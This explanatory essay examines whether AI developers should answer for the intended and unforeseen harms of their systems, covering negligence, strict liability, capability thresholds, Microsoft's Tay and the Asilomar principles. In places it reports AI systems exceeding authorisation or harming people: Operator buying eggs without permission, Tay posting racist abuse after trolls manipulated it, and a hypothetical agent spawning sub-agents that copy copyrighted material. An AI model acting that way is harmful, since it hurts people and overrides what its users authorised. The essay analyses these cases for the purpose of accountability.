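# Developers' responsibility for the intended and unintended consequences of advanced AI, and whether it should begin only above a capability threshold

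## What it means to answer for a consequence

Lawyers, philosophers and legislators disagree about how far AI developers should answer for what their systems do, including effects that nobody wanted or that nobody foresaw. They also disagree about whether this responsibility should apply to every developer or only to those whose systems pass some level of capability. A developer is the company or person that trains an AI model or controls its training and release. A deployer is the company or person that uses the model in a product, service or workflow. One company can be both.

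Much of the difficulty comes from the way developers make modern AI. In traditional software, a programmer specifies what the program will do. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a modern model is a vast array of numbers that a training process fits to patterns in data, and that people cannot simply read off from those numbers how the model will behave. The most capable models are also general-purpose. The same model may write code, discuss a diagnosis and order groceries, so its developer has many more possible accidents to consider than the maker of a system that only drives a car.

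### One fire, told four ways

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent (a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal) that buys supplies for small businesses. A furniture workshop tells it to keep the shelves stocked as cheaply as possible. The agent orders twelve drums of flammable varnish remover. The carrier stacks them against the fence, where they catch fire and burn down the house next door. The neighbour loses $2 million. She has never used the agent and has no contract with anyone involved.

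Purchasing agents have already misbehaved on a smaller scale. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Iskandar Haykel (2025) recounts how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation, despite OpenAI's safeguards against this. The invented case includes a fire because negligence law mainly protects strangers against bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan notes that it imposes a duty to guard against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

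The developer may have intended the fire, having trained the agent to send flammable goods next door because it wanted the land there. It may have foreseen the fire without wanting it, if tests before release showed that the agent sometimes orders dangerous goods without regard to storage and the developer released it anyway because a fix would have delayed the launch. Or it may have overlooked the danger because it never tested what the agent does with flammable goods, though any sensible company in that trade would have. In that last case, the fire was a foreseeable consequence, meaning one that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated, whether or not the developer did.

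The consequence would be unforeseeable if the agent had instead bought a cleaning powder and a wood oil, each sold as harmless, that ignite when stored side by side through a reaction no chemist had yet described. No reasonable developer could have anticipated that fire with the knowledge of the time.

A developer is most to blame for harm it intended. If it foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, it took a risk at other people's expense, and how much we blame it depends on what it stood to gain and what it did to lower the risk. A developer that overlooked a foreseeable harm is at fault for not having looked, though this seems less serious because nobody chose the harm. If ignorance were an excuse, a developer could reduce its blame by cancelling its tests. When nobody could have foreseen the harm, it is hard to find anyone to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

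The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, holds that a person may sometimes cause a foreseen harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns against reading this as a general excuse: the good must be in proportion to the harm, and the person must try to keep the harm small and consider less harmful alternatives. A developer that released the agent to save a week fails both tests. The distinction between intended and foreseen harm is also less clear in practice, because people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, as research by Joshua Knobe has shown. An angry public may well describe a careless release as deliberate harm.

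### Blame, payment and prevention

The word "responsible" is used for three different things: blame for what has happened, an obligation to repair the damage or pay for it, and a duty to prevent future harm. Any of them can exist without the others.

An old case about another fire shows that a person can have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. Neighbours had warned a farmer that his hayrick might ignite by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to some cottages nearby. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still made him pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* uses the case to explain the "objective" standard of care in tort law, which lets private people sue one another for wrongs. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so having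 done his best is not a defence. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American jurist whose 1881 book set the terms of the modern debate, wrote that a man born clumsy might be excused for it "in the courts of heaven", but that his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from guilty neglect.

A developer can also be blameworthy without owing anyone money. If it releases the agent knowing the danger and by luck harms nobody, it has still broken a duty to prevent harm, but tort law gives a claim only to someone who has suffered a wrong.

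Many AI laws create only one kind of responsibility. A statute that requires a developer to test its model before release creates a duty to prevent harm but may give victims no compensation. A no-fault compensation scheme, one of the options Haykel sets out, pays victims without settling who was to blame. Someone who says that developers "should be responsible" may mean either of these, or that victims should be able to sue, or only that the company deserves moral blame.

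### Negligence and the Hand formula

Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Its ordinary form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan finds that this is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The neighbour would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused the fire. If the developer skipped a test, she must show that the test would have prevented the fire, though courts often relax this burden when the carelessness is plain.

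How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer came from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs close by had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The law requires the precaution when

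B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose that, across all the purchasing agent's customers, the chance of a fire like the neighbour's is 1 in 100 over a year, and the loss would be $2 million. Then P × L is $20,000. Requiring a person's approval before the agent buys anything flammable would prevent the fire and cost the developer $5,000, including the delay to the launch. That is less than $20,000, so a developer that leaves the step out is negligent. Paying staff to check every order would cost $300,000, so a developer that leaves that out is not negligent, and not at fault for the odd accident that slips through, even though it foresees that one will.

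Most precautions only lower a risk, and then the thing to compare with the cost is the drop in expected loss. Ramakrishnan supplies figures on another scale, for a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. Safety work costing $10 million would cut its probability from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme would bring it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Moving from the middle programme to the most expensive costs an extra $150 million and removes 0.4% of $200 billion, which is $800 million. By Hand's test the developer must buy the most expensive one. (The developer in the example owns $5 billion, so no rule could make it pay for the whole catastrophe afterwards.)

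The formula is somewhat less precise than it looks. Hand put no numbers into it, and for a new kind of AI failure, P may be close to a guess. Haykel adds that the lack of settled standards for building AI agents leaves courts without a baseline for reasonable care. The formula also gives no reason to take precautions against the unforeseeable fire, because P has to be a probability that a reasonable developer could have estimated beforehand, and nobody had cause to think it was above zero.

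### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which may throw debris somewhere unexpected whatever precautions the crew takes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil adds the example of a neighbour's pet tiger and argues for treating the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, similarly. American courts keep the rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. An agent that orders varnish remover would hardly qualify, so courts would be unlikely to apply strict liability to the workshop fire, and it is used here only for comparison.

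Product liability sits between the two. It applies to those who sell or distribute a defective product, and some of its tests depend more on the product than on the company's conduct. One test, close to negligence, compares the risks of a design with its usefulness. Another requires the product to be as safe as consumers may legitimately expect, so even a careful producer can be liable. Some product laws also allow a development-risk defence, under which the producer avoids liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

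American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service, so it is unclear whether product liability covers it. Product liability also requires a sale or commercial distribution, as Ramakrishnan stresses. If the developer had used the agent only to stock its own offices, and this had caused a fire that burned down the house next door, the neighbour would have no product claim, though she could still sue for negligence.

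The table shows what the developer would owe for the $2 million fire under each rule. It assumes that the rule applies and that the court assigns the whole loss to the developer, although the workshop and the carrier might well share it.

| The developer... | Liability for intent or negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended the fire | $2 million, probably with punitive damages on top | $2 million, with punitive damages possible | $2 million, since a design that targets a house is defective |
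| foresaw it but did not want it | $2 million, because the $5,000 approval step would have prevented it; punitive damages if the developer was reckless | $2 million | $2 million if the missing approval step makes the design defective |
| overlooked a foreseeable danger | $2 million, if testing would have led it to add the approval step | $2 million | $2 million on the same condition |
| could not have foreseen it | Nothing | $2 million | Nothing under a test of risks against usefulness; possibly $2 million under a test of consumer expectations, unless the development-risk defence applies |

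The choice between negligence and strict liability thus matters most for harm that no one could foresee, and for harm that a developer foresaw but could not have prevented at a reasonable cost. Scholars disagree about how many AI accidents fall into these two categories. Weil has argued that negligence cannot cover behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, since there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Courts have said the same of drug companies that market a medicine too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer, sued over its model's dangerous behaviour, had pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict; developers plead instead that they took reasonable precautions.

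Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument where the developer knew, or should have known, that its model carried a substantial risk of misbehaving, even if it could not have guessed how. A company that releases an agent it knows to be erratic has foreseen trouble, even if it never thought of varnish remover. But the argument does not apply to the case of the powder and the oil, where the agent behaved sensibly and the chemistry was unknown. A victim could recover damages in that case only under a rule that does not depend on fault.

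### Where a law can draw its line

A legislature that wants special duties for advanced AI has to decide which systems or events those duties cover, and it can draw the line at any of four places.

A law can set a capability threshold by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most laws that single out advanced AI use compute as a stand-in for capability, and American statutes usually set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A law can instead use tested ability, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without help, or the size of the company, measured by revenue, for example. It can also use the size of the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, so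 it combines a threshold for the developer with one for the harm.

A developer can check its compute, test results and revenue before any harm occurs, but the size of an actual harm is known only afterwards. A threshold based on that size therefore suits a rule about payment better than a rule about prevention, unless the law is worded as a duty to guard against harms of that size.

A law does not need a single cut-off either. In a talk for the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil outlined insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

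A law that drew any of the four lines would probably not cover the neighbour. A small company could have made the agent from a modest model, buying supplies is not an ability that safety testers worry about, and one burned house is not a catastrophe. She could still sue for ordinary negligence, which has no capability threshold. Capability still affects how much care the developer owes, because an agent that can place more orders, with more money and less supervision, can start more and larger fires, which raises P and L.

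## Microsoft's Tay and harm its makers did not foresee

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. The company's research arm and Bing search team had built it, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay imitated a cheerful young American woman. Its makers wanted it to amuse people and to learn habits of conversation from the messages Twitter users sent it. Microsoft already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and hoped to repeat its success.

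Tay posted that the Holocaust was "made up" and that it supported a genocide of Mexicans. It also aimed a sexual insult at the game developer Zoe Quinn. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) reports that trolls had deliberately fed it such material and that the program had absorbed it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounts that Tay first parroted the trolls, then began generating offensive posts of its own. Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

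Trolls were not behind all of Tay's offensive replies. It sent a line about Taylor Swift and rape to an MIT Technology Review reporter who had done little to provoke it beyond doubting that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry.

On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He still described an attack by people who had exploited a vulnerability, and he said that the tweets did not represent what the company stood for. He also pointed out that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the program. But he took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". This was a fairly narrow admission, because he accepted responsibility for a failure of foresight without saying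 that releasing Tay had been wrong.

The people Tay insulted would probably have lost a negligence suit because they suffered no bodily injury or property damage. The case therefore mostly raises a question of moral responsibility, and moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for what a learning machine does.

### Expecting the unexpected

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that Microsoft had no excuse, because its team should have expected Tay to surprise it somehow, even if the developers could not have predicted this particular trouble. Parents reason the same way when they move the knives before leaving a toddler in a kitchen, though they can't predict what the child will do.

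Their evidence comes partly from Lee's post, which describes the team's filters and stress tests. A team that takes such precautions knows that harm is possible. It is unclear how closely anyone at Microsoft was watching Tay. If staff had screened its posts in those first hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones, and the trolls would have had no audience and no way to tell whether they were succeeding. Microsoft could also have controlled what Tay learned from and experimented on volunteers. They think a university ethics board would probably have objected to the experiment as Microsoft ran it. They contrast Tay with Candid, a social network whose software learned from users' posts so that it could hold back hostile ones, but published nothing itself.

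Microsoft could also have taken an easier precaution. Azeem Azhar, an AI specialist quoted in MIT Technology Review, said the company should have made Tay refuse to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide". The burden of this precaution, in the terms of Hand's formula, would have been tiny.

Miller and colleagues overreach in one place, where they repeat their 2008 claim that ignorance of what a program will eventually do is an ethical lapse even when it is unintentional. Applied strictly, this would hold the developer of the purchasing agent at fault for storing a powder beside an oil when no chemist knew they would ignite. The claim is also hard to act on, because a developer who expects only that something will go wrong still doesn't know which precaution to take.

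Trolling was already common on Twitter by 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a program that repeated what users told it, to an audience that included people who enjoyed making programs say obscene things. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. By that standard, Tay's tweets were foreseeable even though Microsoft did not foresee them.

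### Matthias's argument from control

Twelve years before Tay, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines often cannot be responsible for what the machines do. His argument, which covers both moral and legal responsibility, is roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
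2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and the operating manual passes control to the user. If a candle burns a house down, we blame the person who lit it; if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer.
3. A machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings. The manufacturer can no longer predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
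4. The user often can't control it either, because the machine works too fast, has information that the user lacks, or operates where no expert is available.
5. When such a machine causes harm, therefore, there may be nobody who had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias adds that people will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the same work, and so the gap will widen.

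His best example is a lift system in a tall office building that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. If a conference fills one floor for a week, idle lifts start waiting there. One day the system leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the program will eventually settle on the shortest average waiting time, but it can't rule out mistakes along the way, because the program learns by making them.

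Nobody at Microsoft chose Tay's individual tweets or could have listed them in advance, but the company had a great deal of control over the conditions that produced them. It chose to release Tay on Twitter, to let strangers' messages shape what Tay wrote, and to publish the results at once. It also kept an off switch, which it used within a day.

Matthias's claim about prediction is weaker than it looks, because he means prediction of a particular act. In a footnote, he considers that a manufacturer might predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but replies that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. Negligence, however, has never depended on guarantees. The owner of the *Anna C* could not have known that his barge would break loose on that January day, but Hand made him pay because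 the risk was high enough to justify keeping a man aboard. A developer that can estimate roughly how often its program will misbehave, and how badly, has enough information to decide on precautions.

Microsoft could also have supervised Tay. Matthias has in mind cases where nobody is available to check the machine, such as one that diagnoses lung cancer in a rural area with no pathologist, but Microsoft had plenty of people who could recognise a racist tweet. Checking every post would have slowed the conversation and perhaps spoiled it, but that is a drawback to weigh against the harm. Tay was also dispensable, whatever one thinks about doing without medical diagnosis.

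Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts that learn if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main point in Tay's case.

### Sparrow's robot bomber

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gave the argument its best-known form. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It acts for reasons, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same for those reasons would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

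Sparrow would hold a weapon's programmers responsible if they had been negligent, but otherwise he thinks blaming them is unfair. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and he compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

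Holding the commanding officer responsible seems more plausible, because an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unreliable, but he argues that the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less the officer controls who dies. He also argues that the machine can't be held responsible, because punishing it would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but don't understand enough to answer for what they do.

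Matthias responds to the responsibility gap by asking law and morality to adapt to machines that people will use regardless. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not deploy weapons when nobody can answer for the deaths they cause. On his view, a weapon's unpredictability is a reason not to use it and does not excuse those who do.

Little of this would help Microsoft. The company both developed and deployed Tay, so no informed buyer took over the risk. Sparrow's exception for negligence applies if the missing precautions were as easy and obvious as they seem. Tay also did not choose its targets in any serious sense, which makes it more like a stray artillery shell than a child soldier. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes its knowledge of the Holocaust as an ability to identify a noun and draw associations from the material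 it had been exposed to.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), argue that even for weapons, a person can fill the gap by volunteering. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for an autonomous machine's actions in advance. Lee accepted something like this responsibility for Tay, but two days after its release. The weakness of the proposal is that a company can decline to accept responsibility.

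### When not knowing is a fault

Responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. Philosophers usually say that the person must have known what might happen, or should have known. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes two accounts of when someone should have known. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. George Sher holds that no such act is necessary, and that people can be to blame for ignorance that arises from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions.

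On Zimmerman's account, someone at Microsoft is to blame for Tay only if they skipped a test while knowing that it ought to be run. Nothing in Lee's post suggests that anyone did, and the team seems to have believed it had done enough. On Sher's account, the team could be to blame even if it never knowingly skipped a test, provided it was so taken with its friendly test users that it never pictured hostile ones. More facts about the software would not settle this disagreement. This fits the argument by Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, that the debate about AI maps onto much older debates in the theory of responsibility. Tort law avoids the difficulty by applying an objective standard of care.

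Microsoft can also be judged for releasing Tay, rather than for the tweets themselves. Miller and colleagues call it "reckless" to release learning software without a clear sense of how it might develop, and Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about careless releases. On this view, Tay's unpredictability reduces Microsoft's blame for any particular tweet, because nobody there picked the words. But it increases the blame for publishing Tay's output unchecked, because a developer that knows it can't predict its program has a reason to test it for longer and watch it more closely.

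How much unpredictability adds to the danger depends on what the program can do. A chess program whose moves surprise its author endangers nobody, so Miller and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that unpredictable software is "dangerous by design". Tay could publicly insult anyone on Twitter, but it could do little more than that.

Developers of today's AI agents can hide behind unpredictability more easily than Microsoft could. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates a team of further agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general instruction and could not supervise what followed, while the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents, which are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that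 courts examine the system itself for evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would bear on what they intended, its predictions on what they could foresee, and its safeguards on how much care they took. Judges would then trace which person or company had shaped each of these. (Some statutes go further and bar the defence that the AI acted on its own.)

Under this approach, the lack of a working filter for "genocide" would count as evidence of Microsoft's carelessness even if nobody there had thought about trolls. The method can only uncover existing fault that a machine's independence has obscured. Suppose Microsoft had tested Tay on hostile volunteers, installed good filters and had staff monitor it all night, and one vile tweet had still got through. Then Microsoft would have acted reasonably both in releasing Tay and afterwards. The lift manufacturer may be in the same position.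 Matthias's responsibility gap exists only in cases like these, which are much rarer than he supposed.

### Repair without blame

In his essay on moral luck, Bernard Williams introduced the example of a careful, sober lorry driver who runs over a child darting into the road. He observed that we try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but would think it strange if he accepted this too readily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. A bystander may wish that the accident had not happened, but the driver wishes that *he* had not done it and wants to make amends.

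Moral luck occurs when our judgments about people depend on things outside their control. If two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child, we judge that driver far more harshly. Microsoft had bad luck of this sort. If trolls had not targeted Tay that week, the same release with the same missing precautions might have passed for a success, and Microsoft's carelessness would have been just as great but harder to notice.

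Susan Wolf, another philosopher of moral luck, thinks that it is often unclear where a person's responsibility ends, and that it is a virtue to take responsibility for somewhat more than what is clearly one's fault. She would find a driver who dismissed the child's death as bad luck "appalling".

Goetze applies this to software. He says that a person is morally entangled with another being when it is unclear where the person's agency ends and the other's behaviour begins, and that the person then has reason to take responsibility without being to blame. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check for burns and help clean up, while a diner at the next table may simply disapprove. A chatbot on its first day in public is much more like this child than like the grown children in Sparrow's comparison, who have left home.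 The chatbot's developers chose the training data, decided what to reward and judged when training was finished.

So developers owe the victims an apology, an explanation and, if possible, compensation, and they should change the system to prevent a recurrence. Goetze thinks that strict liability does not answer the moral question, because it leaves open how we should judge those who pay. He also observes that developers who disclaim responsibility for a system's harm lose their claim to credit for its successes. A company that would have accepted praise for a charming Tay can therefore hardly disclaim responsibility for Tay's racist posts.

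The theory is less clear about how much is owed. Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger the more central the connection is to someone's identity. That makes sense for a parent or an engineer, but it is an odd way to work out what a corporation owes Zoe Quinn.

Maximilian Kiener offers a firmer rule in *AI and Responsibility* (2025). A person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she met the obligation in full. Answering means explaining and justifying one's conduct to those who suffered and acknowledging one's part in what happened, but it does not imply blame. In one of his examples, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up on clear roads, but its sensors occasionally mistake a gap in the fog for clear air. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Neither decision alone would have caused a crash,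 but together they do. Kiener holds that both must answer, along with any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. He quotes Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", and he sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap.

So although the trolls Microsoft complained about were to blame, their malice does not reduce the company's duty to answer for Tay. Microsoft also can't plead that its program was too opaque to explain. New America concedes that there are limits to interpreting what a learning program has learned, but adds that analysts can assess the makers' programming choices afterwards, and Kiener wants those choices explained.

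However, responsibility depends heavily on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Drivers must guard against collisions, so the lorry driver must answer for one he could not have foreseen. The developer of the purchasing agent must answer for the fire from the powder and the oil if it had to guard against fires in general, but not if it had to guard only against fires from chemicals known to burn. When many people must answer for a harm, the victim also has no indication of who should pay.

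### Is there a gap, and would it be bad?

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI has created a responsibility gap. As John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), if we can trace a machine's action to a human being, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit object of blame, it would make no sense to blame anyone, so nothing is missing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, likewise concludes that autonomous systems need not produce a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

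Tigard is right about Tay, because we can trace its tweets to decisions at Microsoft. He is also right that no one should be blamed where no one was at fault, just as we blame no one when lightning strikes a barn. But an AI system, unlike lightning, has a manufacturer who profits from it, and the people it harms still need compensation even when no one is to blame.

The word "gap" also covers four distinct problems, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021): nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the event to those it affected, nobody who must account for it to the public, and nobody who takes active responsibility for preventing it. Lee's apology partly explained Tay to the people it had offended but did nothing about public accountability. Miller and colleagues complained that American law put few limits on companies that experimented on the public, whereas university researchers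 had to follow protocols to protect their subjects.

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, has a duty to both. She will fail one of them whatever she does, and the choice may haunt her. Handing such decisions to a machine could spare doctors part of this burden, but only if we accept that no one bears full responsibility for the choice. Danaher does not claim that this trade-off is always worthwhile, or that machines always make tragic choices easier to bear.

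Danaher's argument does not apply to Tay, because Microsoft faced no conflict of duties and was not obliged to release a chatbot that week. The argument is also strongest when the person it relieves of responsibility gains nothing from that relief. A company that earns money from a product has a strong incentive to describe its choices as tragic. Even in the hospital, somebody chose the machine and can be asked to explain that choice.

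### What Tay implies for a threshold

Tay was a weak system even for its time. It formed its replies from associations in its training material and the tweets it received. It would have fallen far below a threshold based on today's training compute, dangerous abilities or the size of the harm. A revenue threshold would have covered Microsoft, but a start-up could have released much the same program without meeting it.

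Tay was a weak system, yet it raised the same questions about unforeseen effects that people now ask about advanced AI. Matthias raised most of them using lifts and a robot dog as examples. Unpredictability alone therefore can't justify limiting developers' responsibility to the most capable systems. Tay went wrong because it learned from strangers and published the results immediately, and developers can make that mistake with a system of any capability.

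Miller and colleagues therefore place extra duties, including more testing, longer lead times and something like an ethics board, on developers of any software that learns through contact with the public. This criterion is now too narrow. Most large language models do not change their parameters while they talk to users, so it excludes systems far more capable than Tay. Their developers also have less excuse than Matthias's lift manufacturer, since they can test the same model they are about to release.

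A better argument for a threshold is based on how much damage unexpected behavior could do. When Tay behaved in ways its makers did not foresee, people read vile insults. An agent with access to bank accounts or a power grid could do far worse, which may justify months of outside testing that would be absurd for a joke-telling chatbot. But filtering words and having someone watch the output on launch day take so little effort that they can be asked of any developer.

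## The Asilomar principle on builders of advanced AI

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. The ninth concerns the responsibility of the people who build it.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the list. They read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled the opinions in them and condensed these into a draft. Before the conference, they surveyed the invitees and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added new principles, reworded others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all participants on every version and kept a principle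 only if at least 90% supported it.

Such a high bar favours wording that few people object to, since eleven people in a room of a hundred could block a sentence. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, says in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017) that the principles had to be general enough for people to agree on, yet specific enough not to be empty. The computer scientist Dan Weld says in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he signed despite concerns about the wording of many of the principles. The poll measured agreement only among people the institute had invited. More than 5,700 people have since signed the list.

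### The ninth principle, phrase by phrase

The principle is a single sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It describes the "designers and builders of advanced AI systems" as "stakeholders" in the moral implications of the systems' "use, misuse, and actions". It adds that these people have both a "responsibility" and an "opportunity" to influence the implications.

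*Designers and builders* are roughly what lawyers would call developers, but the term includes individual engineers as well as companies. Greene thought this wording was the valuable part. Engineers say their job is to make the thing work, managers say theirs is to meet the quarterly goals, and both leave safety to lawmakers, who leave it to a commission. Under the ninth principle, builders cannot use that excuse. But the principle does not mention deployers, such as the furniture workshop, or indicate how a junior engineer's share of the responsibility compares with a chief executive's.

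The drafters never defined *advanced*, but they seem to have chosen the word deliberately. The sixth and seventh principles, on safety and on finding out why a system caused harm, apply to "AI systems" with no adjective, while later ones concern "highly autonomous" systems and "superintelligence". The best clue to what *advanced* means is the twentieth principle, which states that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth. If the word means the same in the ninth principle, the ninth may have applied to nobody in 2017. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who signed the principles, commented that AI would bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'".

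Calling developers *stakeholders* does not in itself give them a duty. The OECD defines the stakeholders in AI as everyone involved in it or affected by it. By that definition Zoe Quinn was a stakeholder in Tay, although this gave her no duty to anyone. Any duty has to come from the end of the principle, where "opportunity" softens "responsibility", since people may decline an opportunity without doing wrong. Conn used a firmer version of the principle, with "obligation and responsibility", in *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017).

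The phrase "use, misuse, and actions" is much broader. A workshop that asks the purchasing agent for varnish remover is using it, and an arsonist who asks for the same thing is misusing it. The agent's actions include anything it does without specific instructions, such as ordering twelve drums when one would do. Builders rarely want misuse and often don't want these actions, so the principle plainly covers unintended effects.

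It is less clear whether the principle covers unforeseeable consequences. The OECD's safety principle refers to "foreseeable use or misuse", while the Asilomar drafters included no such limit. But their principle makes builders responsible for shaping the implications, and builders can only shape what they can anticipate at least vaguely. When the powder and the oil ignite, the purchasing agent's developer has a stake in the fire even though it neglected nothing.

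The principle assigns no liability. It mentions neither compensation nor penalties, and the organisers described the whole list as "aspirational goals" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Gizmodo pointed out at the time that developers could violate the principles without consequences. The ninth principle gives developers a moral duty to prevent harm and gives others grounds for blaming those who ignore it.

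### Two declarations without a line

Other declarations cover AI of every kind. OECD governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019, and its accountability principle applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system. How much they must do depends on their role, the context and the state of the art. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* uses "accountability" to mean making sure that systems work properly and being able to show this, for example with records of key decisions. It treats liability as a separate, legal matter. This principle would cover Microsoft, a start-up that released a copy of Tay, the developer of the purchasing agent and the workshop.

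In *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues (2018) also ask everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible. However, they add that if a system has proved reliable and people have used it as intended, it is unreasonable to blame its developers or users for the harm it does. Their declaration therefore covers more systems but fewer consequences than the ninth Asilomar principle. This exemption would clear the developer in the case of the powder and the oil, but not Microsoft, because its chatbot was unreliable and trolls misused it. The exemption concerns only blame and leaves open who should pay for the neighbour's house.

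### Why more might be asked of advanced AI

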